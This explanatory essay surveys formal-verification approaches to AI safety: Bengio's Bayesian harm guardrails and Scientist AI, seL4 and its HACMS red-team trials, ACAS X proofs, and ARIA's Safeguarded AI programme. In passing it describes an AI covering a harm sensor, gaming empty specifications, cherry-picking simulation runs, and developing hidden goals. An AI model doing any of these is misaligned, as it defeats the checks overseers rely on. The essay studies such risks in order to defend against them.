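The plan uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a list of theories about the world and gives each a prior, its probability before any evidence comes in. After seeing data *D*, one multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gave to *D*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior of each theory τ:

P(τ | *D*) = P(τ) P(*D* | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(*D* | τ′)

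Bengio argued that ordinary training tends to settle on one theory that fits the data and ignore others that fit equally well. Suppose an AI's records show only that fires and alarms occur together. These records fit both the theory that fires set off alarms and the theory that alarms start fires. An AI that had settled on the second theory might disconnect the alarms to keep people safe.

Bengio's cautious AI would instead keep track of all plausible theories and reject an action if any of them predicted major harm. If the correct theory is among them, the AI would reject every action which that theory predicts would be catastrophic. Bengio wrote that an AI able to do this would have a "perfectly safe way to act."

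### A floor that may be wet

Suppose the robot from the staircase example has moved from cell 2 to cell 7 in five steps without sliding. Its engineers have three theories about the floor, and at first considered them equally likely.

| Theory | Chance of a slide per move | Chance of five moves without a slide | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0% | 100% | 55.4% |
| Damp | 5% | 77.4% | 42.9% |
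| Wet | 50% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

If the robot slid from cell 7, it would fall down the stairs. The engineers want to block any move with more than a 10 per cent chance of a fall.

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.554 × 0 + 0.429 × 0.05 + 0.017 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent, so the robot may move. The cautious rule uses the highest prediction, 50 per cent, so under that rule the robot must stop. If the floor is wet, the average is far too low. But given the evidence, a dry floor is 32 times as likely as a wet one, and on a dry floor the cautious rule stops the robot unnecessarily.

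A cautious AI also needs a rule for when it may ignore a theory, because someone could always think of a theory in which the next step is fatal.

### Two bounds

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved two main results about this. For independent data, they multiply each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, and select the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the selected theory's prediction. The result has several conditions:

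- The list of theories, which may be infinite, contains the true one, with a prior above zero.
- The observations are independent and all come from the same unchanging distribution.
- No two theories predict the same distribution of observations.
- The posteriors are exact.

The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. A less probable theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

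For the robot, the products are 0, 0.021 and 0.009. The rule selects the damp floor, gives a bound of 5 per cent and lets the robot move. If the floor is wet, the true chance of a fall is 50 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because five observations were too few. But the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough, so the engineers can't use it to decide whether the next move is safe.

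An AI's actions affect what it sees next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues first show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of this posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever rising to twenty times its starting value.

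The guardrail, a check that can block the AI's actions, ranks theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) among the kept theories,

at every moment and for every action. The theories no longer have to predict different observations, but the true one still needs a non-zero prior, and the posteriors must still be exact.

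For 95 per cent confidence, the robot's engineers need α below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. If they choose 0.01, the guardrail keeps the wet-floor theory and blocks the move. After one more move without a slide, that theory's posterior would have fallen to 0.9 per cent, and the guardrail would have dropped the theory and let the robot continue. On a wet floor, a robot makes six moves without a slide only once in 64 attempts, which is within the 5 per cent chance of failure the engineers accepted. With α at 0.05, the guardrail would have dropped the theory after five moves, but the guaranteed confidence would be only about 85 per cent.

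The paper also has a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. The bound is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the robot, it is about 129 per cent, which is useless as a limit on the chance of harm.

### The true theory has to be on the list

If nobody had thought of wet floors, that theory's prior would have been zero, and no evidence could have raised it. Requiring a non-zero prior is therefore the probabilistic form of requiring a world model to include everything that can happen.

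Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can go wrong. Suppose the coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands tails 60 per cent of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5. A lead of 20 heads, which is normal in 10,000 tosses, makes the odds more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of a false theory. Later tosses will reverse the lead, and the posterior will swing for ever between near-certainty in one false theory and in the other.

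Bengio's remedy is to put every possible computer program on the list, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. This makes it much more plausible that the list includes the true theory, but that theory's prior may be tiny. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, its prior is around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. Evidence can still eliminate a false theory that started with the same prior as the true one. Just over 1,000 observations would be enough if each halved the false theory's probability relative to the true one. But to choose α, the engineers must know a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, which they haven't yet identified.

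Some false theories would survive any amount of evidence. One such theory might be that the floor is dry up to cell 7, but that a robot setting off from cell 7 will slide on oil. It matches the dry-floor theory's predictions for every move the robot has made, so the evidence never distinguishes the two. A guardrail that keeps both theories will stop the robot at cell 7 permanently. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. In this example, a person might push the robot across the suspect cell.

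### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms to measure how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see, but it doesn't know which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible theories about which features are rewarded, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely.

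The machine explodes and ends the game if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at about the average reward they expected from the best arm. The agent prefers arms that seem to give high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. It gets up to 25 pulls, and the guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a set limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games.

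| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions under strict limits, many under a 10 per cent limit |
| Uses the average prediction | No explosions under strict limits, frequent ones under looser limits |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocked almost everything |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it blocked very little |
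| Bound for independent data | About as conservative as the guardrail with α near 0 |

At middling values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The theorem guarantees little at these values. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. In practice, the guardrail overestimated the danger more often than the theorem required, but with a large α it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

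Even knowing the true theory did not make a 10 per cent limit safe, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The simulation's conditions also favored the method, because the true theory was always among the candidates and a computer could calculate the posteriors exactly.

### Harm, and the record of harm

The theorems treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and data about it must come from elsewhere. Bengio wanted the AI to consider every plausible meaning of "harm" in light of human culture, perhaps starting from a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He didn't want people to label examples, because an AI could fit the labels too closely.

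Suppose a sensor at the foot of the stairs records falls. One theory defines harm as a fall, and another as a fall that the sensor records. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well. An AI that cared only about the record could cover the sensor. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

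### When a neural network estimates the posterior

Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over all computer programs, so Bengio proposed training a neural network to estimate them. The network might include a false theory, which would make the AI too cautious, or get some probabilities slightly wrong, which further training could correct. Bengio considered it far more dangerous for the network to miss a plausible theory. If the network put the wet-floor theory at 0.1 per cent instead of 1.7, the guardrail with α at 0.01 would drop that theory and let the robot proceed.

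Such a gap is hard to notice, because a network that generates plausible theories will rarely produce one to which it assigns a low probability. Bengio suggested adding a second generator that explores more widely, and supplying theories that people have already published. The AI would then miss only theories that people had missed too. A highly capable AI might still find a plan that depends on one of those missing theories, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

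In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that the estimates can approach the exact posteriors with more computing power, without more data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guardrail safer. But this assurance is only asymptotic, which is weaker than what Dalrymple and colleagues require for strong guarantees. The bound for dependent data holds at every moment if the posteriors are exact, but when a network estimates them, whether the bound holds also depends on the network's error.

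### From a cautious guardrail to a disinterested predictor

In 2025 the emphasis moved from checking an agent's actions to building an AI that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues called such a system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That June, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

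*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its predictor takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" appears only as something a particular source said. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause, a requirement the paper calls consequence-invariance, because a predictor rewarded for accurate forecasts after release might learn to make its forecasts come true.

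The same predictor serves as a guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The system then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm, and withholds it.

This guardrail is less cautious in principle than the one from 2024, because it relies on the predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories. For the robot, that estimate was 3 per cent, not 50. A strict threshold can compensate, but someone has to choose it without a theorem that bounds the true risk.

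### What the 2026 theorem bounds

The new theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. It groups predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* the greatest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

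P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof is short, because the average across groups can't exceed *C* × *R* if the share in every group is at most *C* × *R*. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how small the two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice. Experiments could show that an assumed value of *R* is too low, but experiments alone could not confirm that value.

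They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because one shared fault could cause them all. If one predictor in a thousand failed to recognise that constant flattery can harm people, the relevant share could be one in a thousand.

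The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data gave no hint that floors can be slippery, a predictor that approved the robot's last step would not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. They also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over a whole deployment, even though many small permitted risks could add up.

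### From "provably safe" to "not an absolute guarantee"

In a February 2024 post, Bengio began by asking whether enough computing power could help people design a "provably safe AGI". Later that year, he asked for systems that would be "provably unlikely to take a harmful action", and the bounds in the accompanying paper hold only with some probability. By October 2025 he was presenting *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*. "Safety case" is an engineering term for a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

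LawZero's announcement of the paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero is now working on such agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the approach will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

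The theorem supports the claim that hidden goals are unlikely to arise in training if *C* and *R* are small. LawZero's broader descriptions are bolder. An overview on its research page describes the aim as a highly intelligent system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Bengio said that building honesty into AI can deliver safety.

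Testing that claim will require a working system. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give a finished algorithm or test whether current training methods can produce an accurate predictor. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. By September the organisation had also received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

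## What has formal verification achieved on real systems?

Formally verified systems have been running for years, and some have faced expert attackers, whereas nobody has built Bengio's predictor yet. These verified systems provide the best evidence for the modest claims.

### An operating system's core

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

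The seL4 team described its kernel at three levels. An abstract specification set out the effect of every request a program can make, an executable version added the details of the design, and 8,700 lines of C implemented it. The team proved that each level refines the one above, meaning that the lower level can do only what the upper level allows. The C code can therefore do only what the abstract specification allows, which excludes crashes and endless loops. In the model, programs running on the kernel could do anything, so the proof covers malicious ones too.

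Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries, and the team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take six person-years. Changes also took considerable effort to verify. The team added one simple system call in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week, but re-verifying a set of larger features took up to two person-years.

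Before verification began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. Verification revealed another 144. Many were typos or similar slips, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs covered the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project warns on its website that faults may remain in the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of caches, which people review by hand.

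The 2009 paper also concedes that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. But trying to prove things about a specification is a good way to find its bugs. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes fixed errors in the algorithms or the design.

### A helicopter under attack

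DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A "red team" of professional attackers had six weeks with each version and access to all the source code and design documents (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

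At the start, the red team took control of the quadcopter in flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter's original software within an hour.

The researchers chose to verify only part of the software. They ran the camera software, which they expected to have flaws, on ordinary Linux inside a partition that seL4 kept separate from the rest of the computer. They rewrote critical parts, such as communication with the ground, in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.

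The red team could not break into the rebuilt quadcopter remotely. In the next phase, the researchers gave the team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The team destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter withstood mid-air attacks from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick, with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, told the kernel's mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed when DARPA took the quadcopter there in 2021.

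This is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain an untrusted AI, because the proof of isolation didn't depend on what the confined software would do. But a camera application needs very little control over the aircraft. An AI that plans the route has to send commands that affect the flight, and isolation can't prevent it from choosing a dangerous route.

The requirements also left out some ways of causing harm. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, so they had no straightforward defence against stolen credentials. They also could not stop an attacker from jamming the radio. Fisher and colleagues excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes another kind of attack that threatens the HACMS approach.

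No one proved that the whole aircraft was secure, either. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the project by its seL4 researchers, acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the overall security analysis remained informal. The evidence that the complete helicopter was secure therefore comes partly from a test in which skilled people attacked it for weeks and failed, which is strong evidence by ordinary engineering standards.

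Cost was one reason to verify only selected parts. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that verified, high-assurance software costs $200 to $400 per line. At that rate, verifying all 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have cost $17 million to $35 million.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X is a harder test for the modest reading than seL4, because its purpose is to keep aircraft apart, and proving that it does so requires a model of how aircraft move. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them whether to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It chooses among these instructions using a very large table of scores.

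Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used the equations of motion to derive a "safe region" for each instruction, a set of positions and speeds from which no near-collision can follow if the pilot obeys. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved with a theorem prover that the regions are safe, then compared them with ACAS X's table at 648.6 billion points.

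At one of these points, the table's advice creates the danger. Two aircraft are flying towards each other, 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other after about 22.2 seconds. The lower one is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the other, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot changes anything, the aircraft will reach the same height long before they pass, and will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they do pass.

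ACAS X tells the pilot of the lower aircraft not to climb. The pilot levels off with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared, and gains another 50²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 155 feet while doing so. Meanwhile the other aircraft descends 50 × 22.2 ≈ 1,111 feet. When they meet, the difference in height is

1,200 − 155 − 1,111 = −66 feet,

which is a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to the table's inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers set about improving them.

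If pilots take three seconds to react, a better instruction than the one in the table was available at about 15 billion points, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent include situations where no available instruction was provably safe, so they cannot all be counted as safe. Some of the 15 billion were probably false alarms, because the model assumed that pilots would follow each instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a second later.

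The safe regions depend on perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys promptly, and another aircraft that keeps flying in a straight line at constant speed. In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin and colleagues allowed for later corrections, but acknowledged that their assumptions about flight paths weaken the guarantee. They also mention the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which an older warning system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the controller, so a theorem that assumes pilots obey the system wouldn't have covered that crew.

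*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxed one of these assumptions by letting the other pilot make independent decisions, including decisions that make matters worse. The earlier proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automated the calculation of the safe regions.

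The verification of ACAS X shows that people can prove useful things about moving physical objects. Researchers found faults in a real product early enough for its developers to correct them. They didn't prove that aircraft with the system never collide, and they couldn't have, because no instruction can save two aircraft that are already too close.

### What failed outside the proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes that had machine-checked proofs. The prototypes keep copies of data on several computers, and the team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in them.

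| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

In one system, the developers assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once. But networks sometimes deliver a message twice, which made the server reapply an old update and overwrite newer data. As with the robot on the wet floor, the failure came from a false assumption about the system's environment.

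The results support the modest claims quite well. Distributed protocols are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems had many protocol bugs. The faulty connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long, so developers know where to concentrate their tests. The team's toolkit automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The results are less reassuring against a superintelligent attacker, who needs only one vulnerability to get in. One of the bugs let a client inject extra commands into a request, even though the underlying protocol was correct.

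The computer scientist John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, as Fisher and colleagues describe. The bugs in CompCert, which has a correctness proof, were in an unverified part and in the compiler's model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found no bugs in the verified part that translates the code. The seL4 website explains that the system's developers still run tests, partly to check code that their proofs assume is correct.

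Hardware attacks exploit assumptions even further from the code. One of seL4's theorems shows that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. With Rowhammer, a program can change such data by repeatedly reading its own memory. In 2015, security researchers at Google used this attack to take over a Linux computer from an ordinary program. On vulnerable memory chips, it could also defeat seL4's isolation. The theorem would still be valid, because it applies only to machines whose memory works properly.

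The seL4 proofs also leave out timing channels, through which a program can learn secrets from how long the computer takes to do something.

### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

The verified parts of these systems were ordinary code, and ACAS X chose its instructions from a table. For neural networks, the property researchers have studied most is local robustness. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a stop sign. It is robust around that photograph if it gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε.

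A tiny network shows why this is hard to prove. Let *x* be any number from −1 to 1. The network has two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and its output is *a* + *b*. Each unit can be as large as 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time. One can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is 0 or more, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, and if *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1.

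Each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units may have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by ruling out large groups at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex on 45 networks of that size, which engineers had trained to replace the table in a version of ACAS X for drones. They proved, for example, that certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a given range of distances, and flying towards the drone.

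Tools have since proved local robustness for much larger image classifiers. The annual competition for such tools has included a network with about 138 million weights, but leading language models are far larger.

Local robustness proofs couldn't show that a network does no harm, even with unlimited computing power. Each proof covers only images similar to one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new proof. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same across those images. If the network classifies the original stop sign as a speed limit sign, the proof shows that it misclassifies every similar image in the same way.

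The properties proved about the drone networks come closer to safety, because distance and direction are numbers and engineers can specify which outputs would be dangerous. For a language model, someone would have to specify which sequences of words are harmful, and the verifier would again need a world model that includes people.

### Was Dickson right about AI's help?

Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but he expected major help with formal guarantees against serious AI threats to come only from superintelligence, if at all. He defined AGI as roughly equivalent to a human expert. Human experts had already put millions of hours into physics, biology and proof tools and were still nowhere near the necessary models, so he doubted that even thousands of times as many experts would change much in the near term.

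Omohundro was more optimistic. He cited several specialists' forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

The forecast was too cautious. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A version of the proof that Lean could check was ready the next day. By comparison, Thomas Hales and colleagues took more than a decade to produce a machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres.

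Progress on verified programs is harder to judge. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested "vericoding", in which the AI receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The paper also tested AI on 782 tasks that required proofs for existing Dafny programs. Seven models together solved 96.8 per cent of these, but the best single model solved 89.2 per cent, so Tegmark's figure of 96 per cent seems to count a task as solved if any model solved it. On 4,006 harder tasks in Lean, the best model scored 38 per cent.

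*VeriContest* (2026) made the task more realistic by withholding the specification. For each of 1,006 programming competition problems, AI had to produce the specification, the code and the proof in Verus, a verification tool for Rust.

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | 13.82% |
| Do all three for the same problem | 6.76% |

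In May 2026, proofs were still the biggest obstacle on this benchmark. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the results in mathematics suggest that the score for proofs will rise quickly. Dickson's critics have the stronger case on small programs and pure mathematics. The AI that rewrote zlib did work that would once have taken specialists a long time.

It is less clear whether this refutes Dickson's prediction. A system that settles a famous open problem already surpasses most experts in mathematics, so one could call it superintelligent in that field. More importantly, Dickson thought the main difficulty lay in specifications and world models, which proof scores don't measure.

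### Writing down what to prove

A proof checker can immediately determine whether an AI's proof is correct, so developers can train models on millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. There is no equally reliable way to check whether a specification is right. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and an AI writes the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the verifier will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

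More subtly, a specification can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other. If it requires correct results only for lists that are both longer and shorter than ten items, every program meets it, since there are no such lists. An AI optimized to pass verification could exploit specifications like these.

Researchers have begun to test how well AI translates people's intentions into formal specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is a testing environment for AI agents that do this, and *VerusEval* (October 2026) evaluates AI-written specifications by more than whether the verifier accepts them. But programming competitions are a fairly easy place to start because their problem statements, unlike a request such as "keep the patients safe", are meant to be precise and come with examples.

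World models are even harder to check than specifications. One can test a specification for sorting on a few lists, but a model of how a virus behaves in the body has to be compared with real infections. AI may well suggest better models, plan better experiments and translate what scientists already know into formal language, but the experiments still take time. In the ACAS X work, AI could probably now do much of the proving that took people hundreds of hours. But the proof also assumed that pilots react within five seconds, a figure that came from earlier research on how pilots respond.

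## How did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme change its aims?

The model of flight used in the ACAS X proofs was written by hand. When ARIA launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, David Dalrymple wanted AI to help write such models, so that engineers could verify AI systems that run electricity grids or plan clinical trials. By 2026 the programme's first priority was proving that software is secure.

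### What the gatekeeper was for

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple objected that testing an AI with fixed lists of questions or skilled attackers covers only the cases somebody tries. He wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the risk would have to stay below a set limit at every level of demand within a given range, not only on the thousand past days that engineers had replayed.

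Dalrymple used the word "gatekeeper" for a whole workflow:

1. AI models of roughly human ability consult experts, papers and data, and propose changes to a shared world model and safety specification. People review every change.
2. Developers train another AI to do the task, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that this system's risk stays below the limit, whatever starting condition the world model allows.
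4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the system goes into service.

The AI doing the task could be strongly superhuman, because nobody would have to take its safety on trust. The thesis gives an example of a specification:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

This counts only the harm that the AI adds. It is also strict, because a controller that prevented a hundred injuries would still fail if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a new one.

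Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to answer a particular doubt.

| Area | The doubt | The planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI could not compete economically | A trained controller that has proven risk limits and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
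| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that relies on one in practice |

When ARIA launched the programme in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), it described the gatekeeper as "a safety guarantee" for an AI model or system. ARIA wanted to show, by the end of the programme, that an AI could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Its candidates included grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

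### The agreement that was supposed to follow

Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was that the demonstrations would produce a global scientific consensus. Scientists would agree that it was feasible to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and eventually to defend humanity against rogue AI this way. They would also have to believe that this would take less than 15 years and that, in the meantime, the constrained AI would earn more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could. Rival powers would then have a reason to agree to this approach.

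He illustrated the argument with a simple game. He assumed that people at the time expected the safe route to take 30 years and earn 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI. With those figures, the players don't want an agreement. If the programme succeeded, they would expect the safe route to take 13 years and earn 6 per cent. The game would then become a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too.

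These figures were assumptions, and a stag hunt has a second stable outcome, in which every player races because each expects the others to. The plan therefore depended on rivals trusting each other, which even a perfect gatekeeper would not ensure.

### From "guaranteed safety" to "safety by design"

Dalrymple published version 1.0 of the thesis in February 2024. The changes he announced in version 1.1, titled "Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety", concerned funding. ARIA would involve potential users earlier and was still deciding how to organise the machine-learning work.

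In August, version 1.2 appeared with the title "Constructing safety by design". It shortened Dalrymple's promise to channel AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so" to just "responsibly". It also described the gatekeeper as a workflow for producing "safe deployments of AI" rather than "safe AI systems".

The same version weakened the minimum guarantee by allowing estimates that are only asymptotically correct. Dalrymple explained in the passage on certificates that it was uncertain whether black-box AI could find the necessary proofs, so the programme would also explore certificates that record a randomised calculation. A computer checks these certificates by confirming that the calculation followed the rules and that its random numbers came from a public source.

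The AI must submit the results it gets with the public random numbers, so it can't cheat by repeating the simulations and submitting only the best results. Suppose a plan fails in 1 per cent of simulated runs, and the AI must submit 500 runs. The chance that none of them fails is about 0.7 per cent. If the AI could choose its own random numbers, it could repeat the 500 runs until none failed, which would take about 150 attempts on average, and submit only that set.

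Version 1.2 also describes which applications would suit an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable. The difficulty should come from the number of components involved. A power grid fits this description much better than a new virus.

### Stopping the machine-learning strand

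ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams grants to plan the machine-learning work over three and a half months. One non-profit would then receive £18 million for work planned from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA wanted it to have unusually strong governance and security. Dalrymple had warned that a method for making AI follow any specification could be used with specifications that ignored the people they affected.

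ARIA called off the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably select no team, because many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the money to the scaffolding area, which would now build general tools for verifying software and hardware as well as physical control systems.

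This reasoning is convincing for proof search, since companies have commercial reasons to make AI better at mathematics and code. It is less convincing for the rest of the cancelled work, which was supposed to include training controllers that people could certify as safe over a limited period, with a more cautious backup for when verification failed. A company that sells general-purpose models has little reason to make its networks easy to verify.

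Dalrymple did hope to influence those companies. ARIA would publish its tools as open source, and AI developers could use them in training, where a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

### The firewall

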